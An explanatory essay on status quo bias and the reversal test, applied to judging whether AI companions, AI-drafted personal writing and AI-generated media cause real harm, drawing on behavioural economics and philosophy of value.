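# Status quo bias and genuine harm in judging AI companions, AI writing and AI-generated media

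## What status quo bias is and what counts as a harm

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is already in place. Economists named it in the 1980s, when they noticed how often people stick with the investments and health plans they already have, and philosophers later used the idea to question moral objections to new technology. It is relevant to three recent uses of AI. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing emotional relationship. Delegated writing means having an AI draft words that a person then sends or publishes as their own. Generated media are the images, audio, video and music that AI produces. All three make many people uneasy, and the unease may come from harm, novelty or both.

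Suppose a man confides in a chatbot every night, and his sister finds this sad and slightly creepy. A widow receives a warm condolence note, learns that an AI drafted it, and feels cheated. A listener enjoys a song on the radio until the presenter mentions that it has no singer. These reactions are sincere and may be responses to something real. The sister may have noticed that her brother no longer phones his friends. But she might feel the same if he were sleeping better and seeing more people than before, so she can't judge from her feeling which is the case. She has to find out how he is doing.

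### How common the three practices are

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, carried out in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Of all adults, 24% used chatbots to create or edit images or videos, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or roughly ten million people, for companionship. Asked about the effect on their relationships, 7% of adults said chatbots hurt them, 6% said they helped, and 35% said they did neither.

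Pew's list of uses did not include personal letters, and delegated writing is hard to count because the reader is often not supposed to notice it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment that gives some idea of its appeal. People wrote a paragraph setting out an opinion, edited an AI-written version until they were satisfied with it, and then chose between the two. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of 4,503 cases. Convenience explains little of this, since they had already written their own. In about half of the cases where they chose the AI paragraph, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own words had.

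The share of US adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November, according to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Yet *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC report on a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. The question was about AI in general, so respondents could have been thinking of jobs as easily as chatbot friends. A person can also think a change is too fast without thinking that it harms anyone.

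### The evidence for the bias

Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" already implies a mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference" for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their test is to ask people who object to raising some quantity whether lowering it would be bad too. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines the bias as a disposition to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo, and argues that this preference is sometimes rational. Nebel's wider definition is the better starting point, because under the narrower one nobody could call a reaction status quo bias without first showing that it was irrational.

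Nebel also gives a rough test for the bias, which is to ask whether people would still prefer an option if they learned it was not the status quo. Experimenters can run this test directly by changing which option people believe is the status quo.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs. One question asked them to imagine an inheritance from a great-uncle and choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the great-uncle left a sum of money. In the others, he left a portfolio with a large part already in one of the four investments, and the taxes and fees for switching were insignificant. Each student saw only one version. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when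 the great-uncle already held them and 21% when he held something else.

These are small groups (19 students answered the version with the bonds already in place), and the other three investments moved less. The stronger evidence is the pattern across all the questions, which ranged from budget allocations to the colour of a car. In 46 of 66 comparisons, an option did best as the status quo, less well on a neutral list, and worst when another option was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the data in two equations. If a share N of people would choose an option from a neutral list, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N when another option is. Two options that would split people evenly therefore split them 59 to 41 once one is already in place. Unpopular options gain most. One that 10% would pick from a neutral list rises to about 25% as the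 status quo.

These experiments involved no real money, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same tendency in Harvard employees' choices of health plan and in the retirement investments of faculty across the United States. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original questions in two experiments with a total of 627 American participants. The bias reappeared in three of the questions, including the one about the portfolio, but not clearly in the one about car colour.

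The most striking result comes from a survey that asked California electricity customers about the service they lived with, reported by Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*. The customers understood that their answers would help to set company policy. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe the design in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which the survey marked as their current service. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred their current service and only 5.7% preferred the other group's, even with a 30% cut in rates. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at a 30% increase.

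If customers had judged the packages on price and reliability alone, the two groups should have given similar answers, since Kahneman and colleagues report only minor differences between them in income and electricity use. But Kahneman and colleagues allow that people with frequent outages may have learned to cope with them. A household that has bought candles and a gas stove gains less from reliable power than one that has not, so its preference for the old service is not an error. The same explanation has to be considered for any long-established practice. The survey cannot separate this kind of adjustment from bias. The portfolio question avoids the problem because students had no time to adjust to an imaginary inheritance.

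### Why people favour what exists

One cause of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and colleagues put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums of money. Any change brings both losses and gains, so a person who counts the losses double will turn down many changes that are worth making.

The endowment effect shows this on a small scale. People ask much more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, researchers divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a university mug and named the price at which they would part with it. Buyers said what they would pay for one. Choosers had no mug and decided, at each price, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers faced the same choice between a mug and a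 sum of money, yet the median seller asked for $7.12 and the median chooser for $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. Owning the mug for a few minutes had more than doubled its price. A separate experiment with pens suggests that this happens because people dislike giving up what they have, not because owning a thing makes it more attractive to them. Students who had received a pen were far more likely to choose it over chocolate than students who had not (56% against 24%), but they did not rate pens as any more attractive.

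The same arithmetic can distort a judgment about delegated writing. People already put effort into handwritten condolence notes, so they count the disappearance of that effort as a loss. When delegation produces a note that the sender would otherwise have been too stuck to write, they count it as a gain and give it about half the weight of an equal loss.

Bostrom and Ord point out that students who keep a mug may have grown fond of it, which isn't a mistake. They add that this defence is weaker in ethics. Someone deciding whether a practice is bad for people in general has to do more than report their own attachments.

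A second cause is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students about a tennis player, John, who knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. John intends the same harm in both endings and succeeds. Across their experiments, Spranca and colleagues found that people often rated harmful omissions as less immoral than harmful acts.

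Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two biases using scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred to do nothing, so at least part of apparent status quo bias is reluctance to act. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, estimates omission bias at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. If omission bias affects views of AI companions, people will blame a company for a chatbot that leaves some users lonelier more than they blame a clinic for withholding a chatbot that would have helped.

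People also tend to treat age as a sign of quality. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes five studies of this by Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall. They told half their participants that a brand of chocolate had been on sale for three years and the other half that it had been on sale for 73. Everyone ate the same chocolate, but the second group rated it higher. When asked for their reasons, participants mentioned taste, texture and smell, and nobody mentioned the age of the brand. People influenced by age will sincerely give some other reason for their judgment. The same may be true of a listener who learns that a song has no human singer and then decides that the melody was dull anyway.

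Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, tested status quo bias about technology in four studies with 2,454 adults. They described an unfamiliar device and varied its reported date of invention. People rated the device more favourably when the date fell before their own birth. With real technologies, people's age at the time of the invention strongly predicted their attitude. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) found that people also set a higher standard of proof for accepting a change than for keeping things as they are, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations over seven samples. It may be reasonable to demand proof that AI companions are safe, but anyone who does should also be ready to ask whether the loneliness that exists without them is harmful.

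None of this shows that every complaint about AI is status quo bias. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that people who welcome change rated long-standing or widespread things less favourably. The bias can therefore work in the opposite direction, and an AI enthusiast may be overrating it because it is new. Smiley and Fisher's result would also suggest that young people should mind AI least, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. The worries of people in their twenties are unlikely to be only a result of growing up without chatbots.

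### What counts as a harm

To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. People often compare with the past instead. Suppose a man who confides in a chatbot is lonelier than he was a year ago. The chatbot may not have harmed him, because he may have moved to a new city and would have been lonelier still without it. He could also be happier than a year ago and still have been harmed, if he would otherwise have joined the local choir and made friends. Someone with status quo bias treats the way things were as the baseline and counts every departure from it as damage.

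Whether the chatbot harmed him therefore depends largely on what he would otherwise have done. An hour with it is more likely to be a harm if it replaces an hour with his sister than if it replaces an hour of lying awake. His existing loneliness does not excuse the chatbot's maker. Spranca and colleagues observe that people feel an actor did less when there is another conspicuous cause, although what matters is whether another option would have led to a different outcome.

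The definition gives an odd answer when something else would have caused the same suffering. Suppose an app makes a man miserable, but without it he would have downloaded a rival that made him just as miserable. By this definition, the first app did not harm him, because he is no worse off than he would have been. The sensible response is to also ask whether using companion apps at all harmed him, by comparing his life with them to his life without any.

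Three other complaints sound like claims of harm and often accompany them. One is that a person has been wronged. Suppose the widow never learns where her condolence note came from. The note comforts her, but it falsely says that the sender sat up late searching for the right words. She is no worse off, and probably better off, yet many people would say that the sender wronged her by deceiving her about something she cared about. Such a moral objection can be sound even when nobody is harmed, so evidence that recipients of these notes feel better does not answer it.

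Offence is different from harm. A radio listener who is annoyed to learn that a song has no human singer has had an unpleasant moment, but his life goes no worse for it, and nobody lied to him unless the station passed the song off as a human performance. Strong or constant distress can leave a person worse off, so offence can become harm, but one irritating song does not cause that much distress.

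The last complaint is that something valuable has been lost. Suppose a father who makes up a clumsy song for each of his children's birthdays starts generating the songs with AI instead. The new songs are better, the children are just as delighted, and he has more time to bake the cake. Nobody has been deceived or is worse off by any ordinary measure, but he may still be right to miss the old songs.

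This complaint is the hardest to tell from status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of a small West German town that had to move to make way for a strip mine. Government specialists offered dozens of plans for the new site, and the townspeople picked one extraordinarily like the old town's winding layout, which had grown up unplanned over centuries. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this choice to status quo bias because streets nobody designed are unlikely to suit modern life. They may be right, but the townspeople may instead have loved their crooked streets. In that case, a better road plan would have taken away something they valued and traffic engineers weren't measuring.

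## The reversal test and its limits

Suppose someone had asked the townspeople who kept their winding streets whether they would like streets that wound even more. If they had said no, and had also said no to straighter ones, they would have been claiming that their ancestors, who never planned the layout, had happened on exactly the right amount of bend. That could be true, but it needs explaining. ("We know our way around" would do.)

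Bostrom and Ord turned this kind of question into a test for any quantity that can go up or down. If a person thinks that moving the quantity in either direction would have bad consequences overall, they have to explain why no change in it could improve things. If they can't, there is "reason to suspect" status quo bias. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a 60 mph speed limit. People who oppose both raising it to 70 and lowering it to 50 have to say what is so good about 60.

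Failing the test is only grounds for suspicion, since people can be right without being able to say why. Passing it clears someone of status quo bias, but their view could still be wrong for other reasons. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks it is good for parents to be "open to the unbidden", and he seems to hold that they already have too much influence over what their children are like. Bostrom and Ord concede that he may pass, because he would welcome parents having less influence.

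The test also covers only consequences. Someone may object that a sender wronged the widow by passing off an AI's condolences as his own. That objection involves no quantity to reverse, and Bostrom and Ord deliberately leave room for such moral rules.

### Why the present level is unlikely to be the best

A local optimum is a level of some quantity from which a small move either way makes things worse. On a graph of how good things are against the level of the quantity, the local optima are the peaks. Most curves have only a few peaks, so from nearly every point a small move in one direction would make things better. Someone who says that a small increase and a small decrease would both make things worse is claiming that the current level is a local optimum.

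Some invented numbers show how strong this argument is. Suppose a society is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100 that has three separate, symmetrical peaks. A one-point move makes things worse in both directions only if the society is within half a point of a peak, which has a 3% chance. For a ten-point move, the society has to be within five points of a peak, which has a 30% chance. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on large changes. It is good at exposing resistance to small changes but much weaker against someone who refuses a large one.

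The assumption that a society could be anywhere on the scale matters just as much. A cook who tastes the soup as she salts it will end up near the best amount, so it is not surprising when she turns down both more salt and less. The argument works best for quantities that nobody has been adjusting based on the result.

### Raising intelligence

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Critics worry that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent more destructive weapons. The reversal test is to ask these critics whether safely lowering intelligence would be good. By their reasoning, slightly less intelligent people should build less dangerous weapons, yet hardly anyone wants a less intelligent population. So the critics have to argue that average intelligence is already about right.

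The same question applies if only the rich could afford the treatment. Would the world be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead? That would reduce inequality, but few people would call it an improvement. Bostrom and Ord note that a person of average welfare is an exception. Raising or lowering that person's intelligence would make society less equal, so equality is greatest at their present level.

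Bostrom and Ord then consider four replies a critic could make. One is that evolution has already found the best level of a trait. They accept this for the ratio of heart size to body size, because natural selection would have weeded out hearts that were too big or too small. They reject it for intelligence. Our surroundings have changed. A taste for sugar was once useful but now makes people ill, and reading and arithmetic matter far more than they did on the savanna. A bigger brain used to require scarce food and make birth more dangerous, but plentiful food and caesareans have reduced both problems. Evolution may also never have hit on the right combination of mutations. Above all, it favours traits that help people leave more descendants, and some of these, such as a capacity for cruelty, make life worse.

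The next reply appeals to transition costs, the one-off costs of moving from one arrangement to another. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but it is unclear whether the United States should switch. Someone can make this reply without believing that the present level is ideal, if they think the benefits of changing it don't justify the transition. If people became more intelligent, schools would have to rewrite their curricula, some games would become too easy, and parents would raise children cleverer than they are. Bostrom and Ord answer that these costs come once and the benefits last. Schools rewrite curricula for trivial reasons anyway, and nobody thinks that the clever children of less clever parents should have been born duller. They admit that nobody can add up all the costs and benefits, so people have to guess, and status quo bias can affect their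 guesses.

A critic could also object that raising intelligence offers small possible gains and risks enormous losses. Bostrom and Ord reply that there may be unexpected gains too, and that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as clever as modern people, without being able to foresee music, literature or jokes. The example has some survivorship bias, because only descendants for whom the change went well are here to describe it. Their stronger point is that cleverer people might also be better at preventing existing dangers, such as pandemics, so refusing the change has its own risks.

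The last reply comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that what matters is benefiting people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. On that view there may be no reason to create cleverer people. Bostrom and Ord answer that people alive today would still gain from a cleverer next generation, which could cure more diseases and look after them better in old age. Adults who would hate to become slightly duller also have reason to want to be slightly cleverer. A very large enhancement is harder to defend because it might turn someone into a different person. But children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

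None of the four replies relies on attachment to what already exists, which Nebel and the philosopher G. A. Cohen have defended as a reason in its own right.

### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord devised a two-stage version, the double reversal test, to deal with transition costs. In their thought experiment, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and surely people should take it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd for people to pour more poison into the water, or have brain surgery, to stay at their usual level. Yet people who do nothing end up in the same state as people who took the therapy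 when the water was clean. If the outcome is good in one case, it should be good in the other.

The test applies to a quantity that someone thinks should neither rise nor fall. In the test, an outside force threatens to move the quantity, and people could intervene to cancel the effect. If intervening would be good, the next question is whether people should undo the intervention once the force has gone. If they shouldn't, there is a strong initial case for intervening even without the force.

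According to Philosophical Disquisitions, "status quo" can mean either the present average level of the quantity or whatever will happen if nobody acts. The two usually go together, so a person who likes things as they are need not choose between them. The story works by separating them. When the poison clears, staying at the present level takes effort, while doing nothing raises intelligence. Anyone who now prefers to do nothing was not so attached to the old level. Another check with a similar name is to imagine that the new arrangement is already in place and ask whether one would switch back. An EA Forum entry on the test distinguishes this check from both of Bostrom and Ord's versions.

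Bostrom and Ord say that people's answers already reflect all four replies, because anyone who refuses to re-poison the water has accepted the new curricula and the unknown risks. However, omission bias may partly explain the refusal, since pouring poison into a reservoir is a vivid harmful act. They allow that acting and allowing may differ morally, but think the expected consequences are the same. That is a fair response if people are judging the consequences rather than how it would feel to pour in the poison.

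Christian Weidemann, in *Towards a Heuristic for Nanoethics* (2009), finds the double test useful at times but thinks it can confuse the issue. For many enhancements, the question people need to answer is whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs. Some algebra shows what he might be worried about. Let *B* be the lasting benefit of higher intelligence, *T* the cost of adjusting to it, *C* the cost of giving everyone the therapy and *R* the cost of undoing it. If people refuse to undo the therapy when the poison clears, that shows only that *B* − *T* is greater than −*R*. Recommending the therapy when the water was never poisoned requires *B* − *T* to be greater than *C*. If *B* − *T* is 2, *C* is 5 and *R* is 4, people would keep the therapy after the poison clears, but it would not have been worth giving to them if the water had never been poisoned.

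Bostrom and Ord can reply that *C* is tiny in their story because the therapy is safe and affordable. This reply works for the story, but for a real technology it is better to ask people whether they would undo the change if they could do so without expense or risk, and then to weigh their answer against the expense and risk of introducing it.

The double test does not always favour change. Bostrom and Ord imagine an intervention that would make everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, and being taller has no obvious benefit to make up for replacing them. If something threatened to make people shorter, it might be sensible to give them growth hormone. If the threat then passed, it might also be sensible to stop the hormone so that they didn't grow too tall. Keeping the present height passes both stages. (They add that the example isn't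 realistic, since in practice people have been getting taller because they eat better.)

### What critics have found wrong

The philosopher Steve Clarke, in *The Reversal Test, Status Quo Bias, and Opposition to Human Cognitive Enhancement* (2016), points out that a person may agree that a cleverer population would be better off and still oppose trying to create one, because the attempt could backfire and leave people worse off. The test therefore has to consider the likely results of attempting a change, as well as the change itself. Someone can want her brother to be less lonely and still oppose giving him a chatbot because she expects it to make him lonelier.

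Clarke also thinks that objectors have a lighter burden than Bostrom and Ord suggest. Objectors don't have to show that the present level is a peak, only that a change is more likely to make things worse than better. This helps the cautious, because most people who resist a change have no theory of the ideal level. But the size of the effects matters as well as the odds. A change with a 60% chance of losing 10 units of welfare and a 40% chance of gaining 30 will probably make things worse, though on average it gains 6. Someone could still turn it down, but they would have to explain why they give losses so much extra weight.

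His third criticism is the most damaging to the hope of using the test to settle disputes. Two people may disagree about whether a new technology will cause widespread harm, with one putting the chance at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand, and no available evidence to settle it. The cautious one satisfies the test by citing the risk, the bold one says the risk is exaggerated, and an impartial third person cannot tell which of them is biased. Such disagreements are most common before anyone has used a technology. Chatbot companions now have millions of users whom researchers can study, so some disagreements about them can be settled.

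Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, complains that the reversal test offers a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing cognitive enhancement. He also thinks it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, while people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future of enhanced brains have to prove that they aren't biased.

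The first complaint leaves out other ways to answer the test. A person can appeal to transition costs or risk, or can want the quantity to move in the opposite direction, as Sandel seems to. The second complaint is fair against careless uses of the test. The burden falls only on someone who has claimed that a change would be bad overall, not on someone who says "nobody has shown that this works." Showing that an objection comes from bias also does not prove that the change is good, so its supporters still have to argue for it.

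Nordmann accepts that his charge of a false choice does not apply straightforwardly to the double test, but he thinks this version shows even more clearly what is wrong with treating a human being as a collection of quantities that can each be optimised separately. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), an essay in the journal *Voices in Bioethics*, makes the related argument that psychology, society and nature are closely connected, so the reasons behind an old practice may become clear only after an innovation has upset it. People who cannot give a reason for keeping the practice are therefore not necessarily mistaken. This is a good argument for making small, reversible changes, but a weak one for keeping any particular practice, because it protects every old practice equally. It would also have protected doctors' once-routine practice of hiding cancer diagnoses from their patients.

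Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, replies to Bostrom and Ord that raising and lowering a trait can be bad for different reasons. Raising intelligence might threaten equality, for instance, while lowering it might threaten justice. He is right, but this only partly answers the test. Too little salt makes soup bland and too much makes it inedible. These two faults explain why there is a best amount somewhere in between, but they don't show that the soup already contains it. An objector with two different reasons still has to explain why they balance at the present level.

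Supporters' judgments of a technology should also be checked for bias. Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that status quo bias may not be a particularly important cause of irrational decisions about technology, and that forces in the other direction may be just as strong. He calls these "progress bias" and proposes a test for reducing it. Enthusiasts can also be asked how much of the technology would be too much. Those who have never thought about it may be as poorly placed as the objector to judge the first hour of use.

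### Choosing the quantity for a new technology

Both tests assume that the quantity can go down as well as up, but use of a new technology starts at zero and can't go lower. Zero can also be the best level without any coincidence. For example, thinking that flour should contain no arsenic isn't a sign of bias. Zero is a local optimum whenever the first step up makes things worse. If nobody has any idea whether it does, the chance that zero is a local optimum is about one in two, not 3%.

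People can apply the reversal test only if they describe the change as an increase or decrease in some quantity that existed before it. There are usually several such quantities, and the test can give opposite results depending on which one they choose. Birch similarly objects that Bostrom and Ord place things that may differ in kind on a single scale.

Suppose a man who lives alone confides in a chatbot for an hour every night, and his sister thinks the habit is bad for him. His time with a chatbot has risen from zero to seven hours a week. It could not have fallen below zero, so on this measure there is no opposite change to ask her about.

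A friend who approves of the chatbot might suggest counting the hours in which the man has nobody to talk to. By this count, the chatbot removes seven such hours a week. His sister objects to the reduction, but she would hardly want him to have seven more of these hours, so she seems to think the old number was ideal. Unless she can explain why, she fails the test. But this result depends on counting the chatbot as somebody to talk to, which the sister disputes.

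She might prefer to look at the share of his comfort that comes from people, but that is probably not what she cares about. Suppose people used to provide 80% of it, the dog 15% and the television 5%, and with the chatbot the share from people has dropped to 60%. She thinks this is bad and would be delighted if it rose to 90%, so she passes the reversal test. But if the dog died, the share would rise to about 94%, and she would not be delighted about that. The share could also have dropped to 60% without the man losing anything, if people comfort him as much as ever and the chatbot has added a third to the total.

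She more likely cares about how much company and comfort he gets from people. If the chatbot reduces this, she easily passes the reversal test, because she would welcome an increase. Whether the chatbot reduces it depends on displacement, meaning time or attention given to an AI that would otherwise have gone to other people.

She may instead be thinking of the effort that friendship takes. Friends get tired, have bad weeks of their own and expect him to listen in return, whereas the chatbot is always available and he doesn't have to listen to it in return, so getting a sympathetic hearing takes much less effort. She probably wouldn't want his friendships to be harder work than they are, so she has to explain why the present amount of effort is about right. She could say that with too little he would get out of practice at listening, and with too much he would give up on people altogether.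 As with the salt, this gives her a reason to think that there is a best amount, but she still needs a reason to think that it is near the amount his friendships take now.

The same habit therefore fails the test under one description and passes under another, while under the rest the result depends on further facts. The objector should choose the quantity, because she knows what bothers her. Someone else should then check her choice by imagining that quantity changing for a reason unrelated to chatbots, as with the death of the dog. If she no longer cares whether it rises or falls, she has picked the wrong quantity.

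The double test runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the evening bus stops running for a year and the man can't get to choir practice. He starts talking to a chatbot, and he still has two lonely evenings a week. Then the bus comes back. If he keeps both the choir and the chatbot, he will have only one. Put like that, deleting the app to get back to two sounds as silly as poisoning the water, and his sister would have to admit that he might have done well to start sooner.

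But the poison and the gene therapy both acted on intelligence, while the missing bus and the chatbot may act on different things. If his sister judges by how many evenings he spends with friends, the chatbot never made up for the choir, and the comparison fails at its first step. She could also see the chatbot as a temporary aid that he should give up once he no longer needs it. That position is as consistent as stopping the growth hormone once the threat to people's height has passed. Her case would be stronger if he had started skipping choir practice to talk to the chatbot.

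### When the technology is no longer new

Once people have taken up a technology, their present level of use is no longer zero, and status quo bias can start to work in the technology's favour. If a man who has talked to a chatbot for an hour a night for two years thinks that both half an hour and two hours would be worse, he has to explain why an hour is best.

He might say that he has settled on the amount that suits him. This is a good answer if, like the cook, he has tried less and more and noticed how he felt. It is a poor one if he reached an hour because the app sent reminders and kept asking one more question at bedtime. Bostrom and Ord reject the argument from evolution partly because natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits make for a good life. Similarly, competition between apps favours whatever keeps people subscribing,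 which need not be good for them.

It is also less clear what "leaving things as they are" means when use is growing. Birch objects that Bostrom and Ord treat the present as a fixed point, when people and societies are constantly changing. For AI companions, the status quo could mean the current share of people who use them or the current rules. Keeping that share steady would probably take new rules, since it would probably rise without them. A legislator who opposes both stricter and looser rules for companion apps should be able to explain why laws that mostly predate the apps happen to suit them.

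## Good reasons to keep what exists

A person who can't show that the present level of something is best may still have a good reason to keep it. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its classic formula with New Coke, which was sweeter and had done much better in blind taste tests. The change was a disaster. According to Nebel, customers objected to losing the old drink, not to the new taste. The company later brought the old formula back, very successfully, as Coca-Cola Classic.

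Nebel argues that status quo bias is sometimes right on one plausible view of value, and that people who think all reasons come from desires have no grounds for condemning it. Many economists, by contrast, would call the customers' reaction a mistake because it shows this bias.

### Theories that start from desires

On a desire-based theory, what people have reason to prefer ultimately depends on what they want, so no preference is irrational merely because of what is preferred. David Hume accepted that someone could rationally prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. To call status quo bias irrational, someone who holds such a theory has to find a general rule for preferences that the bias breaks. Nebel considers two possible rules, that preferences should be informed and that they shouldn't be arbitrary.

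Better information would change the minds of some people, such as a man who stays in a badly paid job only because he knows nothing about the alternatives. But the students who favoured municipal bonds when their great-uncle already held them had the same facts about the bonds as everyone else. A theorist could add that ideally rational people ignore the status quo, but that assumes that favouring it is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

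Nebel tests the charge of arbitrariness with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man minds pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. This seems irrational because pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday. But that explanation works only if the nature of pain gives him a reason to avoid it whatever he wants, which is impossible if reasons come only from desires. Nebel also imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. Yet if reasons come only from desires, it is hard to see what mistake a Briton makes by wanting to keep driving on the left.

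This part of the argument gives conservatives little support, because it would also protect an equally groundless desire for change. It also applies only to preferences. If the sister from the earlier example would simply rather her brother didn't confide in a chatbot, a desire-based theory gives no grounds for calling her irrational. But if she says the chatbot is bad for him, her claim could be false.

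### Cohen's conservatism about value

Nebel draws on the left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen to show that the bias can be reasonable. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Nebel takes this to cover practices, cultures and institutions as well as objects.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's view with a statue. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed his *David* and used the same rare material to carve an *Eve* that everyone agreed was more beautiful. Someone who cares only about how much beauty there is should want him to do it. Cohen would object, because *David* is worth caring about as the particular statue it is, not just for the beauty it contains. Cohen also thinks that a thing can matter because of its relation to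 a particular person. For example, a woman has good reason not to exchange the wedding dress she wore for a finer one.

Nebel's example is Job. In the Bible, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives him ten more children and twice as many animals as he had. However lovable the new children are, Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones. The example isn't perfect, because the first children died, which is terrible whatever one thinks about replacement. Marriage avoids this problem. A man who would leave his wife for someone slightly kinder and funnier doesn't love her in the way she probably wants to be loved.

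If Cohen is right, some people who seem to fail the reversal test can pass it. The townspeople who kept their winding streets could say that straighter streets and more winding ones would both have meant losing the layout they loved. It would then be no coincidence that their streets already had the best amount of bend, since they would have said the same of any layout they had grown to love.

Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because other reasons can outweigh the reason to preserve. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, says that a new thing *y* should replace an existing thing *x* only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*), the extra weight that *x* gets for existing. If *David* is worth 100 and gets an extra 15, an *Eve* must be worth more than 115 to replace it. Conservatism about value therefore supports refusing small improvements, which are the refusals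 that the reversal test is best at exposing, but gives much less support for refusing large ones.

Cohen's principle also protects only what is valuable. His example of a mixed case is ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. Nebel thinks that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving good things, and Cohen held that justice always comes first. So the sister can appeal to Cohen to defend her brother's phone calls with old friends, but not his lonely evenings. Nebel doubts that the principle covers Coca-Cola, since the old recipe wasn't valuable for its own sake, though he allows that some customers may have seen it as part of their culture.

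### Whether this is the same bias again

Pugh and colleagues remark in a footnote that Cohen's conservatism looks suspiciously like status quo bias, and that his reply to this worry is not wholly persuasive. Nebel shares the suspicion. He claims that the bias is sometimes justified if conservatism is true, but he offers no new argument that it is true. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that people prone to status quo bias would find Cohen's examples convincing even if his principle were false, so their agreement is weak evidence for it.

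That objection is serious when the only reason to keep the old object is that it exists. But a second case from Pugh and colleagues suggests that people care about more than existence. Suppose there was enough material for both statues, and just after finishing *Eve* Michelangelo thought of an even better statue that he could make only by destroying it. Letting him do so seems much easier to accept than destroying *David*, although *Eve* exists too. Pugh and colleagues conclude that *David* is hard to give up because of its long history with the people who have admired it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that even someone who wants to maximise value can count historical significance as part of a thing's worth. If so, *David* may be worth more than a prettier statue.

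Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from psychology instead. People put time and attention into the things around them, and losing those things hurts. Quigley argues that people shouldn't train themselves out of such attachments, because a person who was always ready to trade up would never be content with anything, including a spouse. This argument is the most useful one for judging new technology, because other people can check whether an attachment exists and how deep it is.

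### When people learn to want less

People get attached to bad situations too. Adaptive preferences form when people scale down their wishes to fit what they are likely to get, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. The economist Amartya Sen wrote about the "hopeless beggar" and the "dominated housewife", who may come to want little more than they have. A good defence of status quo bias would not approve of their preferences.

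The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks status quo bias stops such preferences from showing what is good for a person. On his principle, whether one life is better for someone than another cannot depend on which is more likely to happen. He imagines Erin, who spent years failing to become a dancer, took up painting, and deliberately changed her preferences to avoid frustration. She would now rather be a great painter than a great dancer, but Dorsey denies that this makes painting better for her.

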